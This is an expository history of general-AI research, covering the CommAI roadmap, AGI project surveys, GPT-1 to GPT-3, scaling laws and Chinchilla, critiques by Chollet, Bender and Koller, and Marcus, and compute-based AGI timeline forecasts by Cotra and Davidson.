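Facebook researchers Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni thought a machine should learn somewhat as a pupil does. Their *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015) named two essential abilities: communicating in language, and learning new skills quickly by building on old ones. A network trained on a benchmark typically starts from scratch and needs many examples of one task, so it may never develop the second ability.

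"A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence" (2015) proposed a simple simulated world in which a scripted teacher would set tasks in writing and give rewards. At first the learner might earn a reward for repeating a word. It would then learn to follow commands to turn or move, and later to find an object by combining those skills. A learner that started afresh with each task would fall further behind, so the later lessons would test whether it was reusing what it knew. People would eventually take over from the scripted teacher and give the learner useful work.

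The roadmap described the training environment in much more detail than the learning algorithm. Mikolov and his colleagues listed what the algorithm would have to do but did not have one that could complete the training. A scripted teacher can also respond only to what its programmers anticipated, which limits how much language a learner can pick up from it. Facebook continued the work under the name CommAI.

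### How many projects aimed at general AI

In November 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), the first attempt to list every active AGI project. Baum found 45. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

Most of that increase came from better search methods. The 2020 team added searches of GitHub, where programmers share code, and Crunchbase, a database of companies, and followed up suggestions from readers. When the team applied the same methods to 2017, it found that 70 projects had been active that year. Fifty-seven of them were still active in 2020 and 15 new ones had started, so the total had risen by two, to 72.

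To qualify, a project had to say that it was working on AGI, or do research towards something that people regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It counted as active if it had shown any activity in the previous three years, even an updated website or a blog post. The team left out groups that worked only on hardware or safety for AGI, and separately listed projects that claimed to be working on AGI but showed little evidence of it. The team searched mainly in English and used only public information, so it described its count of 72 projects as a lower bound.

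Fitzgerald and colleagues also excluded groups that worked only on deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. This kept the survey manageable, but it meant that the count depended on groups' declared aims. The 72 projects do not include Google's own research group, which in 2017 published the transformer, the network design used in later language models. They do include DeepMind, OpenAI, Soar, ACT-R and CommAI, along with tiny projects that existed only on GitHub, so not all 72 were serious contenders.

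### What publication and funding rewarded

There is good evidence that task-specific work dominated publication. Brooks compared AGI research with only one speciality, computer vision, but the difference is too large for that choice to explain it. Participation in the ImageNet challenge also grew quickly after a striking success. Twenty-one teams took part in its first three years combined, compared with 36 in 2014 alone. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out most deep learning groups partly because those groups would have dominated the results.

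These numbers do not prove that journals and conferences discouraged general work. Researchers may have chosen narrow tasks because they could make progress on them, and Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the field's focus to the technical difficulty of AGI. *Nature* published DQN, a project with openly general aims, but DQN came with scores on 49 games and a comparison with earlier methods. It could therefore compete on the same terms as work on a single task, unlike a cognitive architecture without a shared test.

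The evidence on funding is weaker, because the surveys recorded staff numbers and types of institution but did not add up budgets. Most of the 72 projects were small or medium-sized (roughly 30 full-time staff or fewer on the survey's scale). Nine had identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research, and the survey found no large government project devoted to AGI as a strategic goal. But money was available for a few ambitious projects. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the European Commission gave the Human Brain Project large-scale support, partly in the hope that simulating a brain would help Europe's economy. The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two that were trying to simulate brains, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain.

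## How language models changed the distinction between narrow and general AI

DeepMind's Atari work used one learning method but trained a separate network for each of 49 games. Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI instead trained networks to predict the next word of a text. By 2020, one of these networks could translate, answer questions and add small numbers, although it was trained as narrowly as AlexNet, on one task with one score.

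### GPT-1 and GPT-2

A language model gives a probability for every possible next piece of a text. The pieces, known as tokens, are words or parts of words. Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

- $x$ is the text and $n$ is the number of tokens in it.
- $s_i$ is the token at position $i$.
- $p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gives that token after seeing all the earlier ones.

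Training adjusts the network so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens people actually wrote. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every position. In the mid-2010s Andrew Ng had hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, and this method turned out to be one.

OpenAI released the model now known as GPT-1 in 2018. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues describe its two stages of training in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. In the first, pretraining, the network learned to predict the text of more than 7,000 unpublished books. In the second, fine-tuning, the team added a small output layer and continued training on labelled examples of one task. Every new task needed its own fine-tuned copy. GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 tasks, and beat the previous best by 8.9 percentage points at choosing the right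 ending for a short story. On one of the smaller datasets, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 56 percent, against 61.7 for an existing system.

Each fine-tuned copy was still a narrow system. But unlike DeepMind's Atari networks, which did not share what they learned, all the copies started from the same pretrained network, so what it had learned about English from books could help with both exam questions and film reviews.

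In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tried to get GPT-2 to perform tasks without fine-tuning. They described existing systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists" and suspected that training on single tasks was a major cause. Building a labelled dataset for every task would take too long, but the web already contained demonstrations of many tasks. One page in their training data included a remark that the word "perfume" sounds better in French, followed by "parfum". A model that can translate will predict that last word better than one that can't. Radford's team speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks because doing so helped it predict text.

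GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), up from 117 million in GPT-1. It trained on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had shared in upvoted links. To get a summary of a news article, researchers added "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often comes before a summary, to the end of the article and let the model continue.

GPT-2's results were uneven. On a test of answering questions about a passage, it scored 55, compared with 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems, which had learned from more than 127,000 examples. Its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it answered only 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions. Still, the summary score fell by 6.4 points when the prompt left out "TL;DR:", so the prompt affected which task the model did. Radford's team judged GPT-2's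 performance without fine-tuning "still far from use-able" in practice.

### GPT-3 and the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used much the same method with a model over a hundred times larger, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They gave the model each task in the prompt, the text that it continues, as an instruction, some worked examples or both, without changing its parameters. They called this in-context learning.

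One of their tests used words with a random symbol or space between the letters. A shortened prompt might look like this:

```
w!i.n/t e.r = winter
c/a.n!d l.e = candle
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =
```

GPT-3 splits the text into tokens and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The first two lines of the prompt make an ordinary English word likely after the last equals sign, and the letters in the third line favour "succession". A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. If the next prompt asks for a translation, the same network handles it and retains nothing from the word puzzle.

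With only an instruction, GPT-3 solved 8 percent of these puzzles. One example raised this to 45 percent, and a hundred examples raised it to 67. Other tasks gained much less from examples, as these scores (in percent) show:

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | None given |
| Reading a reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | None given |
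| Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | A record for answering from memory |
| Analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 57 (average applicant) |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 94 (people) |
| High-school reading exams | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90 (best fine-tuned system) |

Some of the failures were on tasks that people find easy. GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, however the team phrased the question. It could almost never restore a word spelled backwards, such as turning "stcejbo" into "objects". This is probably partly because the network receives words in chunks rather than as separate letters, whereas symbols inserted into a word split it into its letters.

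Arithmetic fell in between. Given examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about 10 percent of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. It also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

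Brown and colleagues did not know to what extent in-context learning involved learning new tasks from the examples, rather than recognising tasks from pretraining. They thought the word puzzles were probably new to the model, but that its ability to translate must have come from pretraining.

People use "general" to refer to three traits: breadth, the ability to learn, and level of performance. GPT-3 had a great deal of breadth and some ability to learn from examples, but its performance ranged from better than the average college applicant's to no better than chance. It was narrow in its training objective but fairly general in its uses. Before language models, classifying a system by its training objective had rarely given a different result from classifying it by its uses.

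### A predictable loss

OpenAI had a reason to expect that a much larger model would be better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many networks of different sizes and measured the loss of each. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. When data and training time were not the limiting factor, the loss followed a simple formula:

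$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

- $L$ is the loss on text that the model has not trained on.
- $N$ is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.
- $N_c$, about $8.8 \times 10^{13}$, is a fitted constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens.
- $\alpha_N$, about 0.076, sets how fast the loss falls as the network grows.

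Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a network with 1.5 billion parameters, which means the network typically assigns the right token a probability of about 10 percent. For 175 billion parameters, it gives a loss of 1.60, or a probability of about 20 percent. The largest network in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, so the estimate for 175 billion is a long extrapolation.

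Kaplan's team found similar laws for the amount of data and computing power, and found that the exact shape of the network hardly mattered. Laboratories could therefore plan scaling by training a few small models cheaply, fitting a curve and estimating how much better a large one would perform before paying for it. People designing cognitive architectures had no comparable way to predict whether another year's work would improve their systems.

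The same study gave advice on how to spend a budget. With ten times the computing power, it recommended a model about 5.5 times larger trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, so each should be about 3.2 times larger. One of their methods fitted this formula:

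$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $N$ is again the number of parameters.
- $E$ is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what people will write.
- $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow.

If the third term is much larger than the second, a bigger model is a poor use of money. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as the company's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much data. It beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests and cost less to run.

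| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training and usually shrinks as a run goes on. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for every model and used losses from partway through long runs to stand in for the results of shorter ones. Those losses were higher than they would have been if the schedule had been set to finish at that point, so training on less data looked worse than it was. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that Kaplan's team, unlike Hoffmann's, did not count the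 parameters that encode the vocabulary. By a rough calculation, these were about a quarter of GPT-1's parameters but less than half a percent of GPT-3's, so leaving them out matters most for small models.

The Chinchilla rule also has limits. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites later work that found a lower optimal ratio of tokens to parameters for higher-quality data. The rule accounts only for the compute used in training, but a company that expects heavy use has a reason to train a small model for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on over ten times as many tokens as the rule suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local fits to experiments, with slopes that can differ under different conditions.

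### Why the loss did not predict abilities

Because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little text depends on adding three-digit numbers, a model could learn to add with almost no effect on its loss. GPT-3's second-largest version, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions, and under 10 percent of the problems in every other arithmetic test. The full model did much better, an improvement that no formula for the loss had predicted.

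MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, gave a similar result. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent on average. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports scores of 25.9, 24.9 and 26.0 percent for three smaller versions of GPT-3, and 43.9 percent for the largest. Testing only the smaller versions would have given no sign that a larger one could do better than guessing.

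Some of this suddenness comes from how people test models. The largest version of GPT-3 was 13 times the size of the next largest, so an improvement that was gradual between those sizes would look like a jump. The arithmetic tests also marked an answer correct only if every digit was right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent, and its errors are independent, its score on five-digit answers rises from 3 to 59 percent. But people can see the steady improvement only if they already know to measure accuracy on each digit, and they can't learn that from the loss.

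*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that scale alone had produced such abilities, and that several expected the trend to continue. Brown and colleagues, however, thought that scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits, and noted that their training objective weighted every token equally, regardless of its importance. They suggested adding images, human feedback and reinforcement learning.

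### Changes in what researchers worked on

A month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay about the previous 70 years of AI research. Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power always eventually outperform other methods. Computing power is roughly fixed during a single project, so building in human knowledge helps. Over a longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and search and learning overtake the hand-built methods. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

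Sutton's advice contradicted that of Brenden Lake and his co-authors, who wanted machines to start with an understanding of physical objects and other agents. Sutton thought researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and build only methods that could discover such things.

Sutton's history in "The Bitter Lesson" is a little too simple. Deep Blue relied on its builders' chess knowledge as well as massive search. He also chose famous successes and left out cases where more computing power failed to help. GPT-3 is better evidence for his view, because nobody had programmed it with grammar or arithmetic. But it fits poorly with his call for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", because it learned almost everything from what people had written down.

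Language models that could attempt tasks they had not been specifically trained for had to be tested on a wide range of subjects. MMLU tested them on subjects including law and physics, which made it possible to compare their results across fields. GPT-3 scored 50 percent in the social sciences and 37 percent in science and mathematics. Forecasters later tried to predict how fast MMLU scores would rise. BIG-bench, a collaborative project from 2022, included over 200 tasks, and the language models of the time did much worse on it than expert humans. Both benchmarks measured breadth better than ImageNet had, but performance on a fixed set of questions is still weak evidence of how a system would handle a task that nobody had thought to include.

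In 2021 more than a hundred researchers at Stanford proposed the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) dates the shift to such models in language research to around 2019. Before then, pretraining language models on unlabelled text was one speciality among several. Afterwards, almost every leading language system was adapted from one of a few pretrained models, such as Google's BERT. Improving one of these models could improve every system adapted from it, but those systems could also inherit its flaws.

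Bommasani and colleagues chose the name "foundation model" over "general-purpose model" because the latter hid the fact that these models were unfinished. They describe a foundation model as a shared base from which people build many task-specific systems. A narrow product could now contain a general model, which made it harder to classify AI by its purpose. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) find in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that older definitions in law and technical standards are hard to apply to foundation models.

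In 2022, DeepMind extended the approach beyond language with Gato, a network with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) cited both Sutton and the scaling laws in support of training one network on every task. The team converted text, images, button presses and robot arm movements into tokens, and trained Gato to predict the text and the actions. The same network could then write captions, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks.

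Gato scored above 50 on more than 450 of the tasks, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the score of a specialist program. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games. A version trained only on Atari beat human scores on 44, so training on many kinds of task seems to have lowered Gato's Atari scores, though Reed and colleagues thought that a larger network might close the gap. Gato removed the need for a separate network for each game, which DeepMind's earlier system had required for 49 Atari games. It was a much weaker example of learning than of breadth, because it had learned its control tasks by imitation, mostly of programs that other researchers had already trained for each one.

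### Chollet: skill is not intelligence

François Chollet, then at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), because developers can make a system as skilled as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general intelligence to learn it, whereas a chess program's skill may come from its programmers' intelligence. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it needed.

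His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of small puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on ideas that people have from early childhood, such as objects and counting, so extra knowledge should not help much.

GPT-3 could pick up a word puzzle from one example, but only after training on an enormous amount of text. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cites an estimate that a young American child hears about 6 million words a year. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens come to roughly 210 billion words, or 35,000 years of listening at that rate. Brown and colleagues listed this inefficiency among the model's limitations.

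Chollet's critics, as in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), accept that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubt that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that Chollet's ARC benchmark measures aptitude for one kind of puzzle. It also describes how systems with large amounts of computing power beat the first version, which led to a harder one, ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but entries had to run on limited hardware, so AI systems without that limit could score higher.

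Chollet's distinction has lasted better than his first test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, which a table of scores does not show. The third version of the test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures efficiency directly by comparing the number of actions a system needs in an unfamiliar environment with the number people need.

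### Bender and Koller: form without meaning

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate one of them by studying the patterns in their messages. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

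One of these two claims is about what systems trained on text can do, and it has held up poorly. Text contains much information about how things in the world relate to each other, including advice about bears, and language models became useful for many practical questions that their training data did not answer word for word. GPT-3's arithmetic was an early, imperfect sign of this.

The other claim is that such a system understands nothing, however well it performs. Like John Searle's argument against strong AI, this claim doesn't depend on test scores, so no score has refuted it. But it has become less relevant to the leading systems, because many now train on images and the results of their own actions as well as on text. Brown and colleagues listed GPT-3's lack of contact with the physical world as a weakness, and the model struggled with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

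### Marcus: reliability

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the more practical complaint that language models were too unreliable to trust. A person who has learned to carry a one can add numbers of any length, but GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply as the numbers got longer. Marcus took such failures as evidence that the models had learned patterns without the underlying rules. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises his remedy, which was to combine learning from data with explicit structure that a system can apply the same way in every case.

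Small error rates matter most in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can't correct itself, will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Scaling reduced errors, as the difference between GPT-3 and its smaller versions shows, and the arithmetic errors of 2020 are no longer a good guide to what models can do. But later systems avoid such errors partly by writing and running short programs, which combines learned patterns with exact rules.

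The ARC results of 2026 also support Marcus's case for hybrid systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* finds that strong systems often combine a search for explicit programs with further training on the puzzle at hand. A trained network usually supplies much of the ability, so the results do not support Marcus's doubts about how much learning from data could achieve. The survey also finds that hybrids do not yet generalise reliably from one version of ARC to the next.

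## Timelines calculated from computing power

Unlike surveys, scaling laws gave forecasters a measurable quantity, computing power, that seemed to drive progress. If forecasters can estimate how much computation general AI would take, they can also estimate when a developer will be able to pay for that much. This method replaces one large guess about the date with several smaller guesses that other people can check.

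### The compute trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated how many arithmetic operations researchers had used to train well-known AI systems. In the largest training runs, the number had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 and grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, the usual pace of improvement in computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase.

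OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. It multiplied the number of graphics processors (two) by the top speed of each (1.58 trillion operations a second) and the training time (five and a half days), then took a third of the result because chips rarely run at full speed. Counting the operations in the network directly gave nearly the same number.

The growth came partly from faster chips but mostly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. The hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds. If spending alone drove tenfold growth each year, the hardware for the largest runs would cost $1 trillion in less than six years. OpenAI thought the trend might continue for several years but did not say how long it would last.

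Growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs slowed almost at once. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that it doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Computing power was also a poor guide to which ideas would matter. The first transformers, in 2017, used roughly 20,000 times less computing power than AlphaGo Zero did that year, but GPT-3 was later built on the same architecture.

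### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning a single AI model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody knew how much computation that would take. The human brain was the one proof that general intelligence was possible, so Cotra looked for ways to count the computation that had gone into producing it, or that a network of similar power would need. She found six, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary from a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists them with the number of operations each implies for 2020 methods:

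| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | A network as powerful as a brain, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
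| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after days to years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that every anchor was too low.

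The lifetime anchor shows how much judgement went into these numbers. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform 10<sup>24</sup> in a billion seconds, or 32 years. GPT-3's training had already used about a third of that without producing transformative AI, and engineers' first versions are usually less efficient than nature's. Cotra therefore set her median ten thousand times higher than this total, and even then she gave the anchor the lowest weight. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> creatures with neurons were alive at any time and that the average one had the brain of a nematode worm.

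The three neural network anchors carried 65 percent of the weight. They multiply three numbers:

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

- $C$ is the number of operations in training.
- $F$ is the number of operations the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives this as 10<sup>16</sup>, which allows for a model ten times less efficient than a brain.
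- $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of work it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.
- $D$ is the number of training examples. A comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) cites her median as 22 trillion.

A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback within about a second, while one learning to run a research project might not get any for months. Cotra's medium horizon ran from 1,000 to a million seconds, with a midpoint on a logarithmic scale of about 32,000 seconds, or nine hours. The product is then 10<sup>16</sup> × 3.2 × 10<sup>4</sup> × 2.2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 7 × 10<sup>33</sup>. Her published median is about four times higher, partly because she gave less weight to the lowest values.

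Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anything from one second to a billion seconds. The horizon depends partly on whether people can break long tasks into short ones. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, gave an example in his summary for general readers. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay by repeating that step, without training on essays as single tasks. Karnofsky thought Cotra's treatment of this point made her dates too late.

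### From operations to a year

At Cotra's 2020 price of 10<sup>17</sup> operations per dollar, the medium-horizon anchor would have cost $300,000 trillion. She expected three trends to close the gap:

- *Hardware*: the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years.
- *Spending*: the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. The cost would then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.
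- *Algorithms*: better methods would reduce the operations required. For the medium horizon, the number would halve every two years until it was a thousand times smaller.

The estimate for algorithms had the least evidence behind it. Cotra's main source, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that matching AlexNet took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on a fixed benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

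The table shows the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, assuming that GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3 percent a year, and that the two limits take effect abruptly.

| Year | Largest training budget | Operations per dollar | Operations a developer can afford | Operations required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
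| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> |

The amount of computation a developer can afford passes the amount required for training around 2044. If the horizon is about four days instead of nine hours, training takes ten times as many operations and the date becomes 2051. If it is just under an hour, the date is about 2040. The longer horizon moves the date more because by the mid-2040s spending has reached its limit and algorithms have stopped improving, so only cheaper hardware still increases the computation a developer can afford.

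Cotra ran a calculation like this for every anchor, using a range of values for the operations required, and took a weighted average of the results. The probability was about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. It reached 50 percent in 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. She expected the model to overestimate the probability for the next few years, when a shortage of data or testing might delay developers even if they could afford the computation. She expected it to underestimate the probability for the distant future, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

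Other people got very different dates from the same model. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters predicted hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their median answers into Cotra's model, kept her anchors unchanged, and got a 50% chance of transformative AI by around 2090. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, recalls setting each parameter to the value he thought right and getting about 2030.

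### Cotra's revision in 2022

By August 2022, Cotra's own median estimate had moved from 2050 to 2040, and her probability for 2036 had risen from 15 to 35 percent. She had been imagining a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially scientific research. Her most important reason for the change was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon produce models that could do the rest. For example, if human researchers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI made them ten times faster, they would need only one year.

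The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, and that training it to do so would require long tasks. But a model that speeds up AI research might need only programming skills, which it could learn from the huge supply of existing code. She therefore gave explicit weight to a model trained much as GPT-3 was, but at roughly the size of a brain.

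Her other reasons included two problems with her earlier forecast. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and correcting this brings the date forward by about four years in the worked example. She had also ignored the possibility that profits from early systems would pay for faster research. Another reason was that deep learning had kept improving with scale, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected.

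Two developments suggested later timelines. Companies had been slower to make useful products from language models than Cotra expected, and the Chinchilla results implied that a brain-sized model would need more data than she had assumed. Readers objected to the second point because discovering a more efficient way to train models should not make general AI arrive later. The objection is right if the goal is a given level of performance, but Cotra's model fixed the size of the network, so a better scaling law could increase its estimate of the computing power needed.

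### Davidson's estimate from past failures

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast general AI without any view about what it requires. He imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard only how much effort was going into the field and that it had not yet succeeded. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

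He started from a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Treat each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at first that every possible chance is equally likely. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

$$\frac{65}{66} \times \frac{66}{67} \times \dots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{65}{81} \approx 0.80$$

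which leaves a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this far too high, because Laplace's rule implies that AI researchers had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their very first year. If the first-year chance is instead 1 in $X$, the same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{AGI by 2036}) = \frac{16}{X + 79}$$

He favoured values of $X$ between 100 and 1,000, based on how often ambitious research fields reach their goals and how often technologies transform society. His central value of 300 gives 4 percent.

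Counting years gives 1960 and 2020 equal weight, although far more people and computers were at work in 2020. When Davidson counted growth in researcher-years instead, his central estimate rose to 8 percent, and when he counted growth in computing power, it rose to 15 percent. He weighted the three methods equally, assigned a 10 percent probability to AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI so far. This gave 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 percent by 2036.

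Cotra's estimate was 78 percent by 2100. Most of the difference between the two figures comes from evidence that Davidson deliberately left out, such as what AI systems could already do. He meant his figure as a starting point for people to adjust. His framework also counters a common argument for very late dates, that researchers have been trying and failing since the 1950s. In the framework, 64 years of failure do little to lower the probability of success. The probability is very low only if one assumed, before anyone tried, that the job would take hundreds or thousands of years.

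### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from members of the public. Its questions on general AI specify tests that a system must pass, which leaves less room for argument about what counts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that on 31 October 2022, the site's combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "weak" AGI by 2028 and of "strong" AGI by 2040.

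The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament used a question of intermediate difficulty. One system had to:

- hold up for two hours against judges trying to expose it as a machine
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game on which DQN had scored nothing, in at most 100 hours of play.

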